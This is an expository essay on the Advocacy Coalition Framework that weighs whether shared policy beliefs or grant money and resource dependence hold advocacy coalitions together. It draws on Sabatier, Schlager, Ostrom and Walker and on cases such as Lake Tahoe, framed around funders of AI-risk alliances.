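# Do Shared Beliefs or Grant Money Hold Coalitions Together? The Advocacy Coalition Framework and AI Risk Alliances

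## The framework, and what the question means

The Advocacy Coalition Framework describes how public policy changes over long periods and how groups form alliances to change it. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s. They argued that legislators, officials, campaigners, companies and researchers team up because they share beliefs about a policy problem, then use money, information and political access to turn those beliefs into law.

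If a funder stops paying for an alliance, does the alliance survive? Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's account suggests that it should, at least in some form, as long as the members still agree. A rival account holds that members cooperate because they depend on money and other resources they get through the alliance, so cooperation can end when a grant does. Another holds that shared beliefs result from years of working together, so members may still agree after the grant that paid for their work ends. These accounts give foundations that fund alliances, including those concerned with the risks of advanced AI, different reasons to expect their money to have a lasting effect.

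### Where the framework came from

Sabatier set out the framework in a 1988 article, *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, after a decade of studying how governments implement laws. He and Jenkins-Smith both wanted to know what role technical information plays in policy disputes. According to Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework*, they also had complaints about the scholarship of the time. They thought that describing policy-making as a sequence of stages, as many scholars did, explained little about causes, and that economists' models assumed people were more rational than they are. They also thought researchers needed to follow a policy for much longer than they usually did.

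Their own first cases came from US energy and environmental policy, the field both knew best. Other scholars soon applied the framework elsewhere. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, counted 34 published case studies up to 1999 and at least 54 more after that, 28 of them on economic or social issues such as taxation, drugs and domestic violence. Most of the definitions below come from that chapter. Sabatier and Weible also conceded that the framework's origins had biased its early versions, which assumed well-organised interest groups, weak parties and many places to appeal a decision. Those assumptions fit Washington better than countries where a few officials and peak associations settle matters by consensus. Revision has continued since, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, brought together eleven case studies from around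 the world.

Sabatier proposed from the start to study policy over "a decade or more". One reason is that the beliefs of people who specialise in a policy area barely change in less time, so a short study would mistake slow change for no change. Weible and Nohrstedt add that it takes years for the results of a decision to appear, for opponents to react, and for anyone to learn from either. The framework's first hypothesis is that the line-up of allies and opponents on major controversies stays rather stable for a decade or so. Testing it on a funded alliance requires following the alliance well past the last payment, since meetings that continue six months after a grant runs out are only weak evidence of that stability.

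### Policy subsystems, mature and nascent

Sabatier and Weible assume that modern policy is too complicated for generalists, so people who want influence must specialise. They do this within a *policy subsystem*, meaning the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one issue in one territory. Sabatier and Weible often use California water policy as an example. A subsystem includes legislators, agency officials, interest groups, the researchers and journalists who follow the subject, and sometimes judges.

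Drawing a subsystem's boundary takes judgement, because subsystems overlap and sit inside one another. Sabatier and Weible recommend following the institutions that structure the interaction. For example, they count car pollution in the United States as a subsystem separate from air pollution in general, because it has its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own large units in the federal and Californian agencies, and its own industry lobbies and researchers.

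In a *mature* subsystem, participants see themselves as a community of experts and have long tried to influence policy. Agencies, interest groups and research institutes have also long had units that specialise in the topic. A *nascent* subsystem lacks these features. Age in years is only a rough guide to maturity. On Putah Creek, in California, public agencies had long had units for the creek's water, but the interest groups and the research were only five to eight years old, and Sabatier and Weible placed the subsystem between mature and nascent.

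Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs that a subsystem is nascent: an issue, or a way of framing it, has newly reached the political agenda; governments have adopted no policy on it, or only a first one; and it is not yet clear which level of government should deal with it. They too treat maturity as a matter of degree. They studied three young Swiss subsystems, on fracking, food waste, and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

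Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith built their hypotheses on mature subsystems, where people know what they think and who agrees with them. In young subsystems, Ingold and colleagues expected beliefs to shift and fit together poorly, and cooperation to follow no clear pattern of belief. Earlier studies had suggested that common enemies, trust, self-interest and a partner's resources affect who works with whom at that stage, and that "coalitions of convenience" may result. So an alliance's collapse is weaker evidence against the framework in a young field than in a mature one, which matters for AI policy.

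### Three tiers of belief

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith use "beliefs" to mean both values and views about facts, and they arrange these beliefs in three tiers. Sabatier studied two decades of the fight over land around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, a dispute that shows how the tiers differ.

*Deep core beliefs* are general values and assumptions that span most policy issues, such as how to rank liberty against equality, whose welfare comes first, and what government should do and what it should leave to markets. They include a person's position on the left-right scale. Sabatier and Weible trace these beliefs largely to childhood and regard them as very hard to change. An example would be a Tahoe landowner's conviction that the state should generally leave property alone.

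*Policy core beliefs* apply such values to a whole subsystem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith list eleven components, including how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and how much authority government should have. At Tahoe, a view on how badly building harms the lake would be a policy core belief. General values don't always carry over to a specific field. Sabatier and Weible point to American conservatives who prefer markets nearly everywhere, but accept that markets fail to control water pollution and support a much larger role for government there.

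This tier includes the *policy core policy preferences*, the positions people take on the subsystem's main choices. A preference qualifies if it concerns the whole subsystem, is highly salient, and has divided people for some time. At Tahoe the choice is whether to develop land or preserve it. Sabatier and Weible suggest that such preferences "might be the stickiest glue that binds coalitions together", but they report no test of the comparison.

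*Secondary beliefs* are narrow beliefs about particular rules, budgets, or conditions in one place. They are the easiest to change because changing them requires less evidence and agreement among fewer people. Tahoe's developers and preservationists might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe, while still disagreeing about everything else.

Allies can share a policy preference and still disagree about other parts of the policy core. Weible and Sabatier found that recreational and commercial fishers in California both opposed marine protected areas but disagreed about what had caused the problem. Their coalition split into two subgroups that coordinated differently. Looking only at their shared opposition would have missed this division, and looking only at a joint letter signed by a funded alliance could miss a similar one.

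### Advocacy coalitions and coordination

An *advocacy coalition* is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their action to a non-trivial degree over time. Two groups that both want to preserve Tahoe but never take account of each other are not a coalition, nor are two that cooperate on a single project but disagree about the policy core. Sabatier and Weible expected most subsystems to contain two to five coalitions, each with members from many kinds of organisation.

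*Coordination* means working towards similar policy goals. In strong coordination, allies make a plan and carry it out together. In weak coordination, they watch what their allies do and adjust. For example, if one Tahoe group goes to court, another focuses on the planning agency. Weak coordination takes fewer resources, so allies have less opportunity to free ride, meaning to enjoy the results without doing the work. It also suits organisations that the law bars from formal alliances.

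This scale makes it harder to say whether a coalition has survived a loss of funding. A joint plan usually needs somebody to convene meetings and keep the plan going, which is the kind of work that grants pay for. Watching an ally and adjusting takes little more than attention. A coalition could therefore lose its secretariat and monthly call when the money stops and still exist by Sabatier's definition. A researcher who checked only whether the organisation had closed would conclude that the coalition had ended, but asking former members whom they still take into account might show that it continues in a reduced form.

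### Where money comes in

Before 2007, the framework's diagrams showed each coalition with beliefs and resources, but researchers had studied beliefs and almost ignored resources. In 2007, Sabatier and Weible named six kinds of resource.

| Resource | How a coalition uses it |
|---|---|
| Formal legal authority | Members who hold office make the decisions; allies try to get sympathisers elected or appointed, and lobby the rest |
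| Public opinion | Supportive voters elect the coalition's allies and sway officials |
| Information | Evidence on the problem and on the costs of each option helps to win arguments, persuade officials and firm up the coalition's own membership |
| Mobilizable supporters | Sympathetic members of the public demonstrate, campaign in elections and raise funds |
| Money | It buys the other resources: research and think tanks, access to candidates, media campaigns, advertising for supporters |
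| Skilful leadership | Leaders offer an attractive vision, spend resources well and bring in new ones |

Here, money is something a coalition spends. The definition of a coalition does not mention it, and Sabatier and Weible note that poor coalitions often rely on volunteers as a cheap substitute. The listed uses of money are all directed outside the coalition, at officials, voters and the public. Sabatier and Weible mention a use inside the coalition only for information, which can firm up membership.

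The list leaves out a second role that money can play. A foundation's grant may pay for a report that the coalition sends to legislators, which is the use Sabatier and Weible describe and can help the coalition win. The same grant may also pay the salary of the person at a member organisation who attends the coalition's meetings, which gives the organisation a reason to belong. The dispute between the framework and its rivals is largely about this second role, and whether the coalition would exist without the grant.

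Scholars who use the framework have treated this question as open. Sabatier and Weible listed the role of resources in coalition membership and stability among the topics that needed more research. Weible and Nohrstedt cite arguments that access to resources matters for forming and maintaining coalitions, but write that empirical work on it had only begun. In *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*, Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020) list resources as one of five attributes of a coalition, along with policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination and stability. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 45 works, describes how Sabatier first treated matching beliefs as the main driver of coordination, and how later writers kept that driver and added others.

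### Belief-based and resource-based coalitions

Two labels, neither of them Sabatier's, help distinguish the rival accounts. A *belief-based coalition* is one whose members would keep cooperating without outside money because they share policy core beliefs. A *resource-based coalition* is one whose members cooperate mainly because of the money or other resources they receive through it. Most real alliances probably lie somewhere between the two, with some members who would stay if the funding ended and others who would leave. Both kinds of coalition hold the same meetings and sign the same letters while they are funded, so telling them apart requires a cut in funding or a good substitute for one.

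The labels describe alliances, and an older pair of terms describes the organisations inside them. A *material group*, such as a trade association, exists to serve its members' economic interest, and a *purposive group* exists to advance a cause. Either kind of group can join a resource-based or a belief-based coalition. A Tahoe property developer is a material group with a direct stake in building, so it needs no grant to side with other developers. An environmental charity is a purposive group, but it may depend on one grant after another, and when the money ends it can lose the capacity to cooperate with allies even if its convictions remain.

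In 1993 Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added the hypothesis that leaders of purposive groups are more constrained in the beliefs and positions they can express than leaders of material groups. The most recent challenge to this hypothesis is Pechmann and Hinkel's *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026). They used interviews and documents to study Germany's handling, between 2000 and 2021, of some 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped at sea after the Second World War. They distinguish *material beliefs*, about short-term benefits to oneself or one's group, from *purposive beliefs*, about longer-term benefits to society. They found that both kinds of actor were constrained when they spoke about their own kind of motive and freer when they took up the other side's.

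At first, the pursuit of money and political influence helped keep in place a German policy of removing munitions only when they posed an immediate danger. Later these interests aligned with environmental goals, and actors with either motive joined in calling for systematic clearance. One case can't establish a general rule, but it illustrates a recurring difficulty in studying funded alliances. When the allies' interests and beliefs favor the same policy, an observer can't tell which of the two keeps them together.

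### Forming, lasting and winning

People who ask whether a coalition "works" may mean that it formed, lasted, or changed policy, and these outcomes may have different causes.

Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, called early for an explanation of how coalitions form and how they maintain themselves. Garic (2025), in *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, finds many studies of how long coalitions last but little theory or evidence on how stable ones emerge from a young subsystem. A literature scan by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025), a grant-maker, cites evidence that coalition members look for partners they *believe* share their views, and that agreement on policy instruments alone is not enough to form a coalition. It adds that the importance of shared beliefs varies with the type of coalition. A companion scan by the foundation (2025)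 covers the conditions for success.

The loss of a funder most directly tests whether a coalition lasts, but the definition of a coalition can bias that test. If stability is one of a coalition's attributes, as it is for Weible and colleagues, then a researcher who collects examples of full-fledged coalitions has already excluded many of the alliances that fell apart. Coalitions in that sample will look durable whatever held them together. To find out whether money mattered, the researcher has to start with alliances at their founding, or at the moment of the funding cut, and count the failures too.

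Whether a coalition wins depends heavily on things it doesn't control. In the 1999 version of the framework, a large disturbance from outside the subsystem was necessary but not sufficient for major policy change. Sabatier and Weible's example is the Iranian revolution of 1979, which changed American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. In 2007 they added two other routes: a disaster within the subsystem, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill, and a negotiated agreement between exhausted opponents. At Lake Tahoe, coalitions that had fought for decades without either side winning outright negotiated an agreement in the 1980s. Pechmann and Hinkel found that the collaboration behind Germany's new munitions policy arose partly from the break-up of existing coalitions and the arrival of new actors, so a count of surviving coalitions would have missed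 the policy change.

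## The case that shared beliefs hold coalitions together

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's case for beliefs starts from the assumption that people who specialise in a policy area hold strong beliefs about it and want to turn them into policy. Many economic models assume instead that people rationally pursue simple material interests. Sabatier and Weible argue that researchers have to find out what people value and shouldn't rule out altruism in advance, though they don't claim that these specialists are selfless.

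The account still has to explain why people who want the same thing would take the trouble to work together, and why they would continue for ten years or more.

### From filtered evidence to lasting allies

People in a policy dispute take in new information through *perceptual filters*, the beliefs they already hold. They accept what fits those beliefs and discount what doesn't. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) trace this idea partly to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited time, information and attention.

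Suppose a new study finds that Lake Tahoe has become cloudier. A preservationist takes it as proof that building harms the lake, and a developer blames a wet winter. Both remain about as sure as before, but they trust each other less because each has seen the other dismiss what looked like plain evidence.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith combined this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, which finds that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Sabatier and Weible infer that people in politics remember their defeats better than their victories. But they cite research only for the unequal weighing, and people could mind a loss more without remembering it longer.

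People who distrust their opponents and mostly remember the times those opponents won tend to overestimate their power. Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin described this in 1987 as the *devil shift*, the tendency to see opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. A Tahoe preservationist might believe that developers control the planning agency, even though they lose half their cases there.

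People who want to turn their beliefs into policy have to do so before their opponents succeed. Few can do it alone, so they need partners who will share resources and take on part of the work. The devil shift makes this need feel more urgent and makes cooperation with the other side look foolish or dangerous. People therefore look for partners with similar policy core beliefs.

The same process helps keep coalitions together. Sabatier and Weible expect the devil shift to make ties within a coalition denser, and they warn of "group-thinking" among its members. They think members are exceedingly unlikely to give up policy core beliefs voluntarily. As long as the dispute lasts, members have the same opponents and the same reason to stay.

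The weakest part of this argument is the step from a shared enemy to shared beliefs, because two allies can fear the same opponent without sharing policy core beliefs. A trade union and a chamber of commerce, for example, could both exaggerate the power of a planning agency and team up against it while agreeing on little else. Beliefs still matter here, because they affect whom a group regards as an opponent.

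The argument also depends on conflict. Sabatier and Weible concede that their model of the individual explains how disputes escalate better than how they calm down. In countries where major reforms need broad consent, they expect coalitions to be more inclusive, share information with opponents and limit the devil shift. Weible and Henry, in *Advocacy Coalitions*, write that the standard picture of a coalition fits best in advanced democracies, on established issues and in intense, sustained conflicts. Where no organised opposition exists yet, people have no opponent whose threat they can exaggerate, and under the belief account they have less reason to ally.

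### The hypotheses about loyalty

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith turned this reasoning into testable hypotheses. The first is that line-ups of allies and opponents stay rather stable for a decade or so, but it covers only major controversies in which policy core beliefs are in dispute. The 1993 wording, which Schlager reprints in *Policy making and collective action*, used only the term "core beliefs". The later wording makes clear that the dispute must be about the subsystem itself, not only about general values.

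Because of that condition, allies who split over one budget line do not count against the hypothesis, and neither do organisations that change partners on a minor bill. The word "rather" is also vague. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith set no number of defections that would refute the hypothesis, so two researchers could disagree about whether a coalition that lost a third of its members in ten years was stable.

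Another hypothesis is that members of a coalition will show substantial consensus on the policy core, and less on secondary matters. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected some differences even on the main issues, and predicted in a separate hypothesis that government agencies would usually take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies.

Sabatier defines a coalition partly by its members' shared beliefs, so a researcher who sorts organisations into coalitions by belief cannot then treat agreement within each coalition as a finding. Weible avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people involved in Californian marine protected areas which organisations they sought to coordinate with. The clusters of coordination overlapped with clusters of policy core belief, as he had expected.

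Based on such work, Sabatier and Weible wrote that network analysis had confirmed that coalitions are "principally held together by common beliefs". Their claim goes further than the evidence. An overlap between beliefs and ties is consistent with it, but could also have other causes.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also predicted that an actor or coalition will give up secondary beliefs before admitting weaknesses in the policy core. Under pressure, Tahoe's preservationists might accept larger houses on a few plots long before they would accept that building does the lake no harm. If the hypothesis is right, allies can settle many of their quarrels easily, since each can concede on rules and budgets without giving up the beliefs that brought it into the coalition.

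Some evidence weakens this case. Sabatier and Weible report that Nohrstedt found in a 2005 study of Swedish nuclear policy that actors gave up some policy core beliefs for short-term gains in party unity and votes. Political parties may be a special case because they have to win elections across many issues at once. Even so, the study shows that actors can compromise their policy core beliefs for strategic reasons when the stakes outside the subsystem are high enough.

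### Coalitions of convenience

In 1988 Sabatier rejected the idea that short-lived "coalitions of convenience" dominate policy-making. His definition of an advocacy coalition excludes them because it requires shared beliefs, which groups with different aims lack, and coordination over time, which an alliance for a single vote lacks.

The definition determines what to call such alliances, but not how common they are or how long they last. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, accept that coalitions of convenience exist and write that they are "likely to be short-lived". They assume this in their study of climate policy in nine countries and did not set out to test it.

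By 2004, researchers had found both short-term and long-term coalitions. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) suggested that the findings varied because few scholars had followed coalitions systematically over time, and most had not separated disputes about fundamental interests from disputes about secondary ones. If Zafonte and Sabatier are right, the same organisations can form both short-term and long-term coalitions. A carmaker and an environmental group might support the same rule on how to test exhaust fumes, then return to opposite sides when legislators debate how much pollution to allow.

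Outside money makes it harder to interpret how long a coalition lasts. Coalitions of convenience should be short-lived because the convenience runs out, but a patron who renews a grant every two years can keep one going. When a coalition has that kind of funding, its surviving for ten years shows little about what its members believe.

### Why allies don't leave the work to each other

Allies who share beliefs can still free ride. If a lawsuit keeps a Tahoe hillside free of houses, every conservation group in the area benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the suit. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965, and Schlager's main objection to the framework was that shared beliefs don't solve it.

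Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith gave three reasons in 1999 why coalitions might overcome it:

- **Low transaction costs.** Allies who share beliefs trust one another and are willing to divide costs fairly, so they spend less effort on reaching and policing agreements.
- **Exaggerated benefits.** The devil shift leads people to overestimate what they would lose if their opponents won, which makes helping their allies look more worthwhile.
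- **Cheap forms of coordination.** Weak coordination costs so little that allies have less reason to avoid it.

An invented example shows how the three reasons differ. Suppose a conservation group values the empty hillside at $100,000, and its help with the lawsuit would raise the chance of winning by two percentage points. Its help is then worth $2,000 to it, so if its share of the legal bill is $5,000, it does better to stay out. If a devil shift doubles the loss it fears, the value of its help rises to $4,000. Trust among the allies might cut its costs to $4,500, but the group would still stay out because its costs would exceed the value of its help.

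Now suppose the group can read its allies' court papers and make the same points at a hearing it would attend anyway. This costs $300 and raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, but that is worth $500 to the group even without any devil shift, so it joins in. Other figures would give other results, and a larger devil shift could bring the group into the lawsuit. The example shows why weak coordination matters so much to the argument. Such coordination keeps the coalition together by asking less of its members, which also limits what the coalition can achieve.

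The devil shift might also discourage people. A group that believes developers control every agency and court may conclude that its help would make no difference, and decide not to take part. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's reasoning works only if people exaggerate how much defeat would harm them more than they exaggerate the odds against them.

In 2007 Sabatier and Weible admitted that no empirical study had investigated any of the three reasons. They urged scholars to test these reasons against Schlager's rival explanations. Much of the research that followed her criticism addressed a related question, whether organisations with similar beliefs are more likely to coordinate. According to Satoh and colleagues, numerous studies found that they are. In a 2023 review, Nohrstedt counted this link among the framework's best-established findings.

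The three reasons could explain the link between shared beliefs and coordination, but so could other things, such as a foundation that gives grants only to groups with similar views and asks them to work together. Findings about conflict come closer to a test. Satoh and colleagues cite research in which similar beliefs and coordination went together more closely in settings with more conflict, where one would expect the devil shift to be strongest. They also give a simpler explanation, that conflict tends to set people with different beliefs against each other. To test the devil shift directly, a researcher would need to compare each organisation's estimate of its opponents' power with a better measure, then check whether the organisations that overestimate most also contribute most to their alliance.

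### Allies who share one demand

A coalition's strongest bond may be agreement on a specific policy rather than its members' deepest beliefs. General values last longest, but they are a poor guide to whom to work with on a particular issue. Two people can both rank liberty above equality and still disagree about drilling for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Sabatier and Weible use that dispute as one example of a conflict over a policy core policy preference. Someone who wants to forbid the drilling knows what to campaign for, who the opponents are and which organisations to call. Sabatier and Weible write that such preferences supply the vision that guides a coalition's strategy, unite allies and divide opponents.

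An alliance can therefore include people with very different views of the world. A church that sees the refuge as God's creation, a hunting club that wants to protect the caribou and a left-wing group that distrusts oil companies could all oppose drilling there without agreeing about religion, guns or capitalism. To count as a coalition, they must share policy core beliefs, and their opposition to drilling is one of these.

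It is less clear whether one shared demand is enough to hold a coalition together. Sabatier and Weible find that measuring two or three policy core beliefs will usually identify at least two coalitions in a subsystem. They recommend measuring as many as possible, because disagreement over the remaining beliefs often explains why coalitions divide into factions. The Alaskan allies might split over how serious the danger to wildlife is, or whether hunting adds to it. Their alliance would still differ from a coalition of convenience, such as one formed to support a single clause of a bill, because the demand they share covers the whole subsystem and people have fought over it for years.

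Deciding which demands belong to the policy core takes judgement. Satoh and colleagues give the example of nuclear power in climate policy. In principle it is a secondary matter, one of several instruments for cutting emissions, but in many countries it is so controversial that it acts more like a core belief, though the conflict may later fade. They therefore measured which beliefs divided people in each subsystem and treated those as the core. This is reasonable as long as the researcher identifies the divisions before looking at who works with whom. If a researcher decides only after an alliance breaks up that the quarrel must have been about the policy core, no break-up could count against the theory.

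### What this implies for grants

Sabatier and Weible list twelve hypotheses, five about coalitions, two about policy change and five about learning. None of them concerns grants or patrons, so the implications for funders are an inference from the rest of the argument, not one that Sabatier and Weible drew themselves.

When allies already share policy core beliefs, a patron's money should add capacity and can take them from weak coordination to a joint plan. In the Tahoe example, a grant of $5,000 would bring the conservation group into the lawsuit. Without the grant, the group would go back to making its allies' points at hearings, but it would not change sides. A grant could also introduce organisations that agree but have never worked together. The money would then help create a coalition that should be able to continue without it.

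When the members do not share a policy core, grant money holds them together more temporarily. It covers the cost of taking part for a group that otherwise has little reason to join. That group has less basis for trusting its partners and may not fear the same opponents, so it is likely to leave when the payments end or soon after. Paying for workshops in the hope that the members will come to agree is unlikely to help within an ordinary grant period. Sabatier and Weible expect learning from experience and new information to take ten years or more, and to change secondary beliefs more than the policy core.

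An alliance around one major demand falls between these cases. It should survive the loss of a grant while the demand is still in dispute, but it may well break up once its members have won, even if its funder is still paying.

The belief account allows for joint activity to fall steeply after a grant ends, partly because staff leave. Sabatier and Weible note that turnover destroys trust between negotiating opponents because trust grows out of personal relationships. The same is probably true among allies. If the grant paid the people who knew each other, cooperation becomes harder when they leave, even though their organisations still agree.

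It would be harder for the belief account to explain organisations that agreed on the policy core before the grant but stopped taking any account of each other after it ended, even though the dispute continued. Organisations that kept cooperating for a decade without outside support, despite never sharing a policy core, would be just as hard to explain.

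## The case that money and dependence hold coalitions together

In *Policy making and collective action* (1995), the political scientist Edella Schlager argued that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had described what coalition members believe without explaining why they act together. She found that Sabatier and his colleagues had given almost all their attention to beliefs and very little to coordination, which Sabatier's own definition of a coalition requires. She thought only two of the twelve hypotheses they published in 1993 came near to implying that members need to act collectively. That count is a little harsh, since the hypothesis about stable line-ups does concern allies, but even that one describes a pattern without explaining it.

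Schlager's main example was a study by Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair of offshore oil leasing in the United States between 1969 and 1986. They found two stable, opposed coalitions, one of environmental groups and one of oil companies, with federal agencies in between. Schlager objected that they had identified these coalitions by what the members said, without checking whether the members acted together. On that evidence, the environmental coalition could have been several organisations that held similar views and worked alone.

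People who share a goal can still disagree about many things. Schlager mentions fishermen who all believe they would be better off if they limited their catch. A quota based on past catches favours those who have fished there for years, while one based on vessel size favours those who have spent most on their boats. The fishermen have to settle this before they can press for a policy. They then have to agree on a strategy, divide the costs and find a way to ensure everyone keeps their promises. More ambitious coalitions also cost more. A joint association that does research and monitors its members costs much more than an agreed lobbying line.

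If Schlager is right, money plays a larger role than Sabatier gave it. If allies who agree still fail to cooperate because of the cost, then whoever pays the cost has a lot of influence over whether they cooperate and for how long. The framework assumes that beliefs are stable, but Schlager pointed out that nobody knew whether stable beliefs produce stable coalitions.

### What a funder supplies and what it undermines

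Schlager drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, through self-governing voluntary associations. Ostrom listed conditions that help such people organise, and Schlager thought they could apply to political coalitions. Neither was writing about foundations, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference from their work.

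| Ostrom's conditions for forming a group | What an outside funder can do |
|---|---|
| Most people think they will suffer unless the rules change | Pay for research that might persuade them, though some may join for the grant without being persuaded |
| The new rules will affect most of them in similar ways | Compensate a group that stands to gain less |
| Most of them value benefits that continue into the future | Help with long grants, or shorten their horizon with one-year grants |
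| Information, decisions and enforcement cost little | Pay for staff, meetings and shared research |
| They trust one another and return favours | Pay for regular contact, but harm trust if they compete for the same money |
| Their number is small and stable | Choose a few members and keep them, or add many to make the coalition look broad |

A funder helps most with the costs of organising. Schlager predicted that people who share beliefs are more likely to reach at least minimal cooperation if they meet repeatedly, can get information cheaply and believe that some available policy would treat each of them fairly. A grant can pay for the meetings and the information, but it can do less about fairness, which depends mostly on the policy the coalition wants.

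Ostrom's conditions for lasting cooperation are harder for a funder to meet. It should be clear who benefits from the group's work, and members' benefits should bear some relation to their contributions. Members should be able to change the rules, and monitors should be members or answer to them. Penalties should be graduated, and members should have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. The government should not challenge the group's right to organise.

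A grant can interfere with several of these conditions. When a foundation writes the terms, it sets rules that members can't change. It may also do the monitoring, through reports that members send to the foundation instead of to each other. Members then get little practice at holding their allies to a promise, and nobody is left to do so when the grant ends. If the foundation's only choice is whether to renew the grant, it can't adjust the penalty to fit the violation. And if every member receives the same sum whatever it does, rewards no longer depend on contributions.

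A foundation could avoid this by letting a committee of members divide the money, check one another's work and decide what to do about a member that does too little. Such a coalition would probably lose some activity when the grant ended, but its members would already know how to run it.

Schlager also thought that allies are unlikely to pay for closer coordination if most of the benefits go to other coalitions or to society. A cleaner lake benefits everyone nearby, whereas an oil company that wins a lease keeps the profits. Schlager's reasoning therefore suggests that cause-based coalitions need somebody to subsidise their joint work more than business coalitions do.

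She noted that a subsidy can come from inside the coalition when one member values the result so much that it pays most or all of the costs of coordination, and the others can join cheaply. Olson called this a privileged group. A foundation that shares the coalition's aims can play the same part, which complicates the contrast between money and belief. The small members may be there because of the grant, while the foundation pays because of its convictions. The coalition then depends on the beliefs of its largest contributor, and it is in danger if the foundation's board changes its mind, even if every other member still agrees.

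### What members get from belonging

Schlager's argument built on an older dispute about why interest groups exist. According to Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), David Truman argued in 1951 that groups arise more or less spontaneously when people become aware of a shared frustration. Olson's free-rider argument challenged this view, and afterward anyone explaining a group's survival had to say what its members got from belonging.

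Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson had already classified these rewards into three kinds in 1961. *Material* incentives have a money value, such as wages or a discount. *Solidary* incentives come from the company of other members, and include friendship and status. *Purposive* incentives come from working towards the organisation's stated aims. Clark and Wilson argued that people go on contributing to an organisation only if it keeps supplying incentives of some kind.

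A funded coalition may supply all of these. Its member organisations receive money, their staff make friends, and everyone can feel they are helping the cause. When the grant ends, the money stops at once. The friendships can last longer, especially if the staff keep their jobs. The satisfaction of helping the cause doesn't depend directly on the grant, but it may fade if the coalition can no longer achieve much.

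Robert Salisbury's 1969 exchange theory put more emphasis on the organiser, whom he treated as an entrepreneur offering members benefits in return for their dues. Members leave if the benefits aren't worth the price, and the group fails if the entrepreneur can't cover the costs. In a review of group membership theories, Sabatier described Salisbury as following Olson in treating material self-interest as the key motive, but added that most contemporary exchange theorists relied on a wider range of incentives and gave more weight to political beliefs. Exchange theory therefore requires members to get something they think is worth what they contribute, but that doesn't have to be money.

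If a foundation grant covers the organiser's salary and meeting costs, the organiser no longer has to offer members enough to persuade them to pay.

Walker's survey found that outside support was common. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national voluntary associations concerned with public policy, excluding trade unions and business corporations, and received 564 usable replies. Earlier scholars had mostly studied how leaders attract and keep members, but Walker concluded that the origins and survival of groups depend even more on how well their leaders raise money from outside the membership.

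Most of Walker's groups served an occupation or an industry. About a fifth (117) were citizen groups that anyone could join whatever their job, such as Common Cause and Citizens for Clean Air. These include most of the groups organised around a cause, which the theory predicts will have the most trouble. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Walker wrote that associations for disadvantaged people will typically be short-lived if they rely entirely on their members for money and offer them mainly purposive incentives.

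The survey is good evidence that patrons mattered to American interest groups, but weaker evidence that a group will close without one. Walker found his groups in a directory of organisations that existed in 1980, so the survey missed groups that had already closed, including any that never found a patron or had lost one. Patrons may also choose groups they already agree with, so a funded group's survival could depend as much on its beliefs as on the money.

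Walker was also studying single organisations, which may have to close if they lose their only grant. A coalition may be easier to give up, because its members can survive without it. An environmental group that loses its coalition grant, for example, can go back to its own campaigns.

### Needing what others control

Organisations get more than money from each other. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the core of *resource dependence theory* in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that no organisation can produce everything it needs, so it has to deal with others that control the rest. It depends on them more when the resource is important, when somebody else decides who gets it, and when there are few other sources.

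A foundation that provides 80% of a charity's budget has much more influence over it than one that provides 10%, particularly if no other funder is interested in the subject. If the foundation asks the charity to join a coalition, the charity may find it hard to refuse. The foundation doesn't have to threaten anything, because the charity's director can work out that refusing might put the funding at risk.

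Organisations also depend on one another for information, access to officials and legal authority. A scholarly passage quoted in *Resource Dependency Theory*, a note on Marc Hudson's website, argues that influential organisations in policy networks control most of the resources that others need, so weaker ones often end up in unequal relationships with them. On this view, a small group works with a powerful ally because the ally can provide access to officials, whether or not they agree. Researchers have since tested this explanation against shared beliefs by asking organisations whom they work with.

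Dependence can hold a coalition together without any outside grant. Walker notes that trade unions gave money to other interest groups, such as the National Council of Senior Citizens. When a union campaigns on the same side as a group it funds, the funding comes from within the coalition. The end of a foundation's grant wouldn't affect that tie, but a quarrel with the union might.

Schlager had proposed adding theories of collective action to the framework, and Fenger and Klok (2001), in *Interdependency, beliefs, and coalition behavior*, similarly added dependence between actors. Like Schlager, they complained that the framework did not explain how people with certain beliefs develop and maintain a coalition. They hypothesized that both can be explained by what the actors believe and how much they depend on each other.

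They distinguish *symbiotic* interdependence, in which one actor's work helps another, from *competitive* interdependence, in which it hinders the other. Suppose one environmental group has lawyers and another has members living along the coast. Each needs what the other has, so they are likely to cooperate closely if their beliefs are similar. Two groups that agree but don't need each other have less reason to do more than follow each other's work. If two groups need each other but have no strong views on each other's main concerns, they may form a coalition of convenience. Two groups that agree but compete for the same donors may find it hard to work together.

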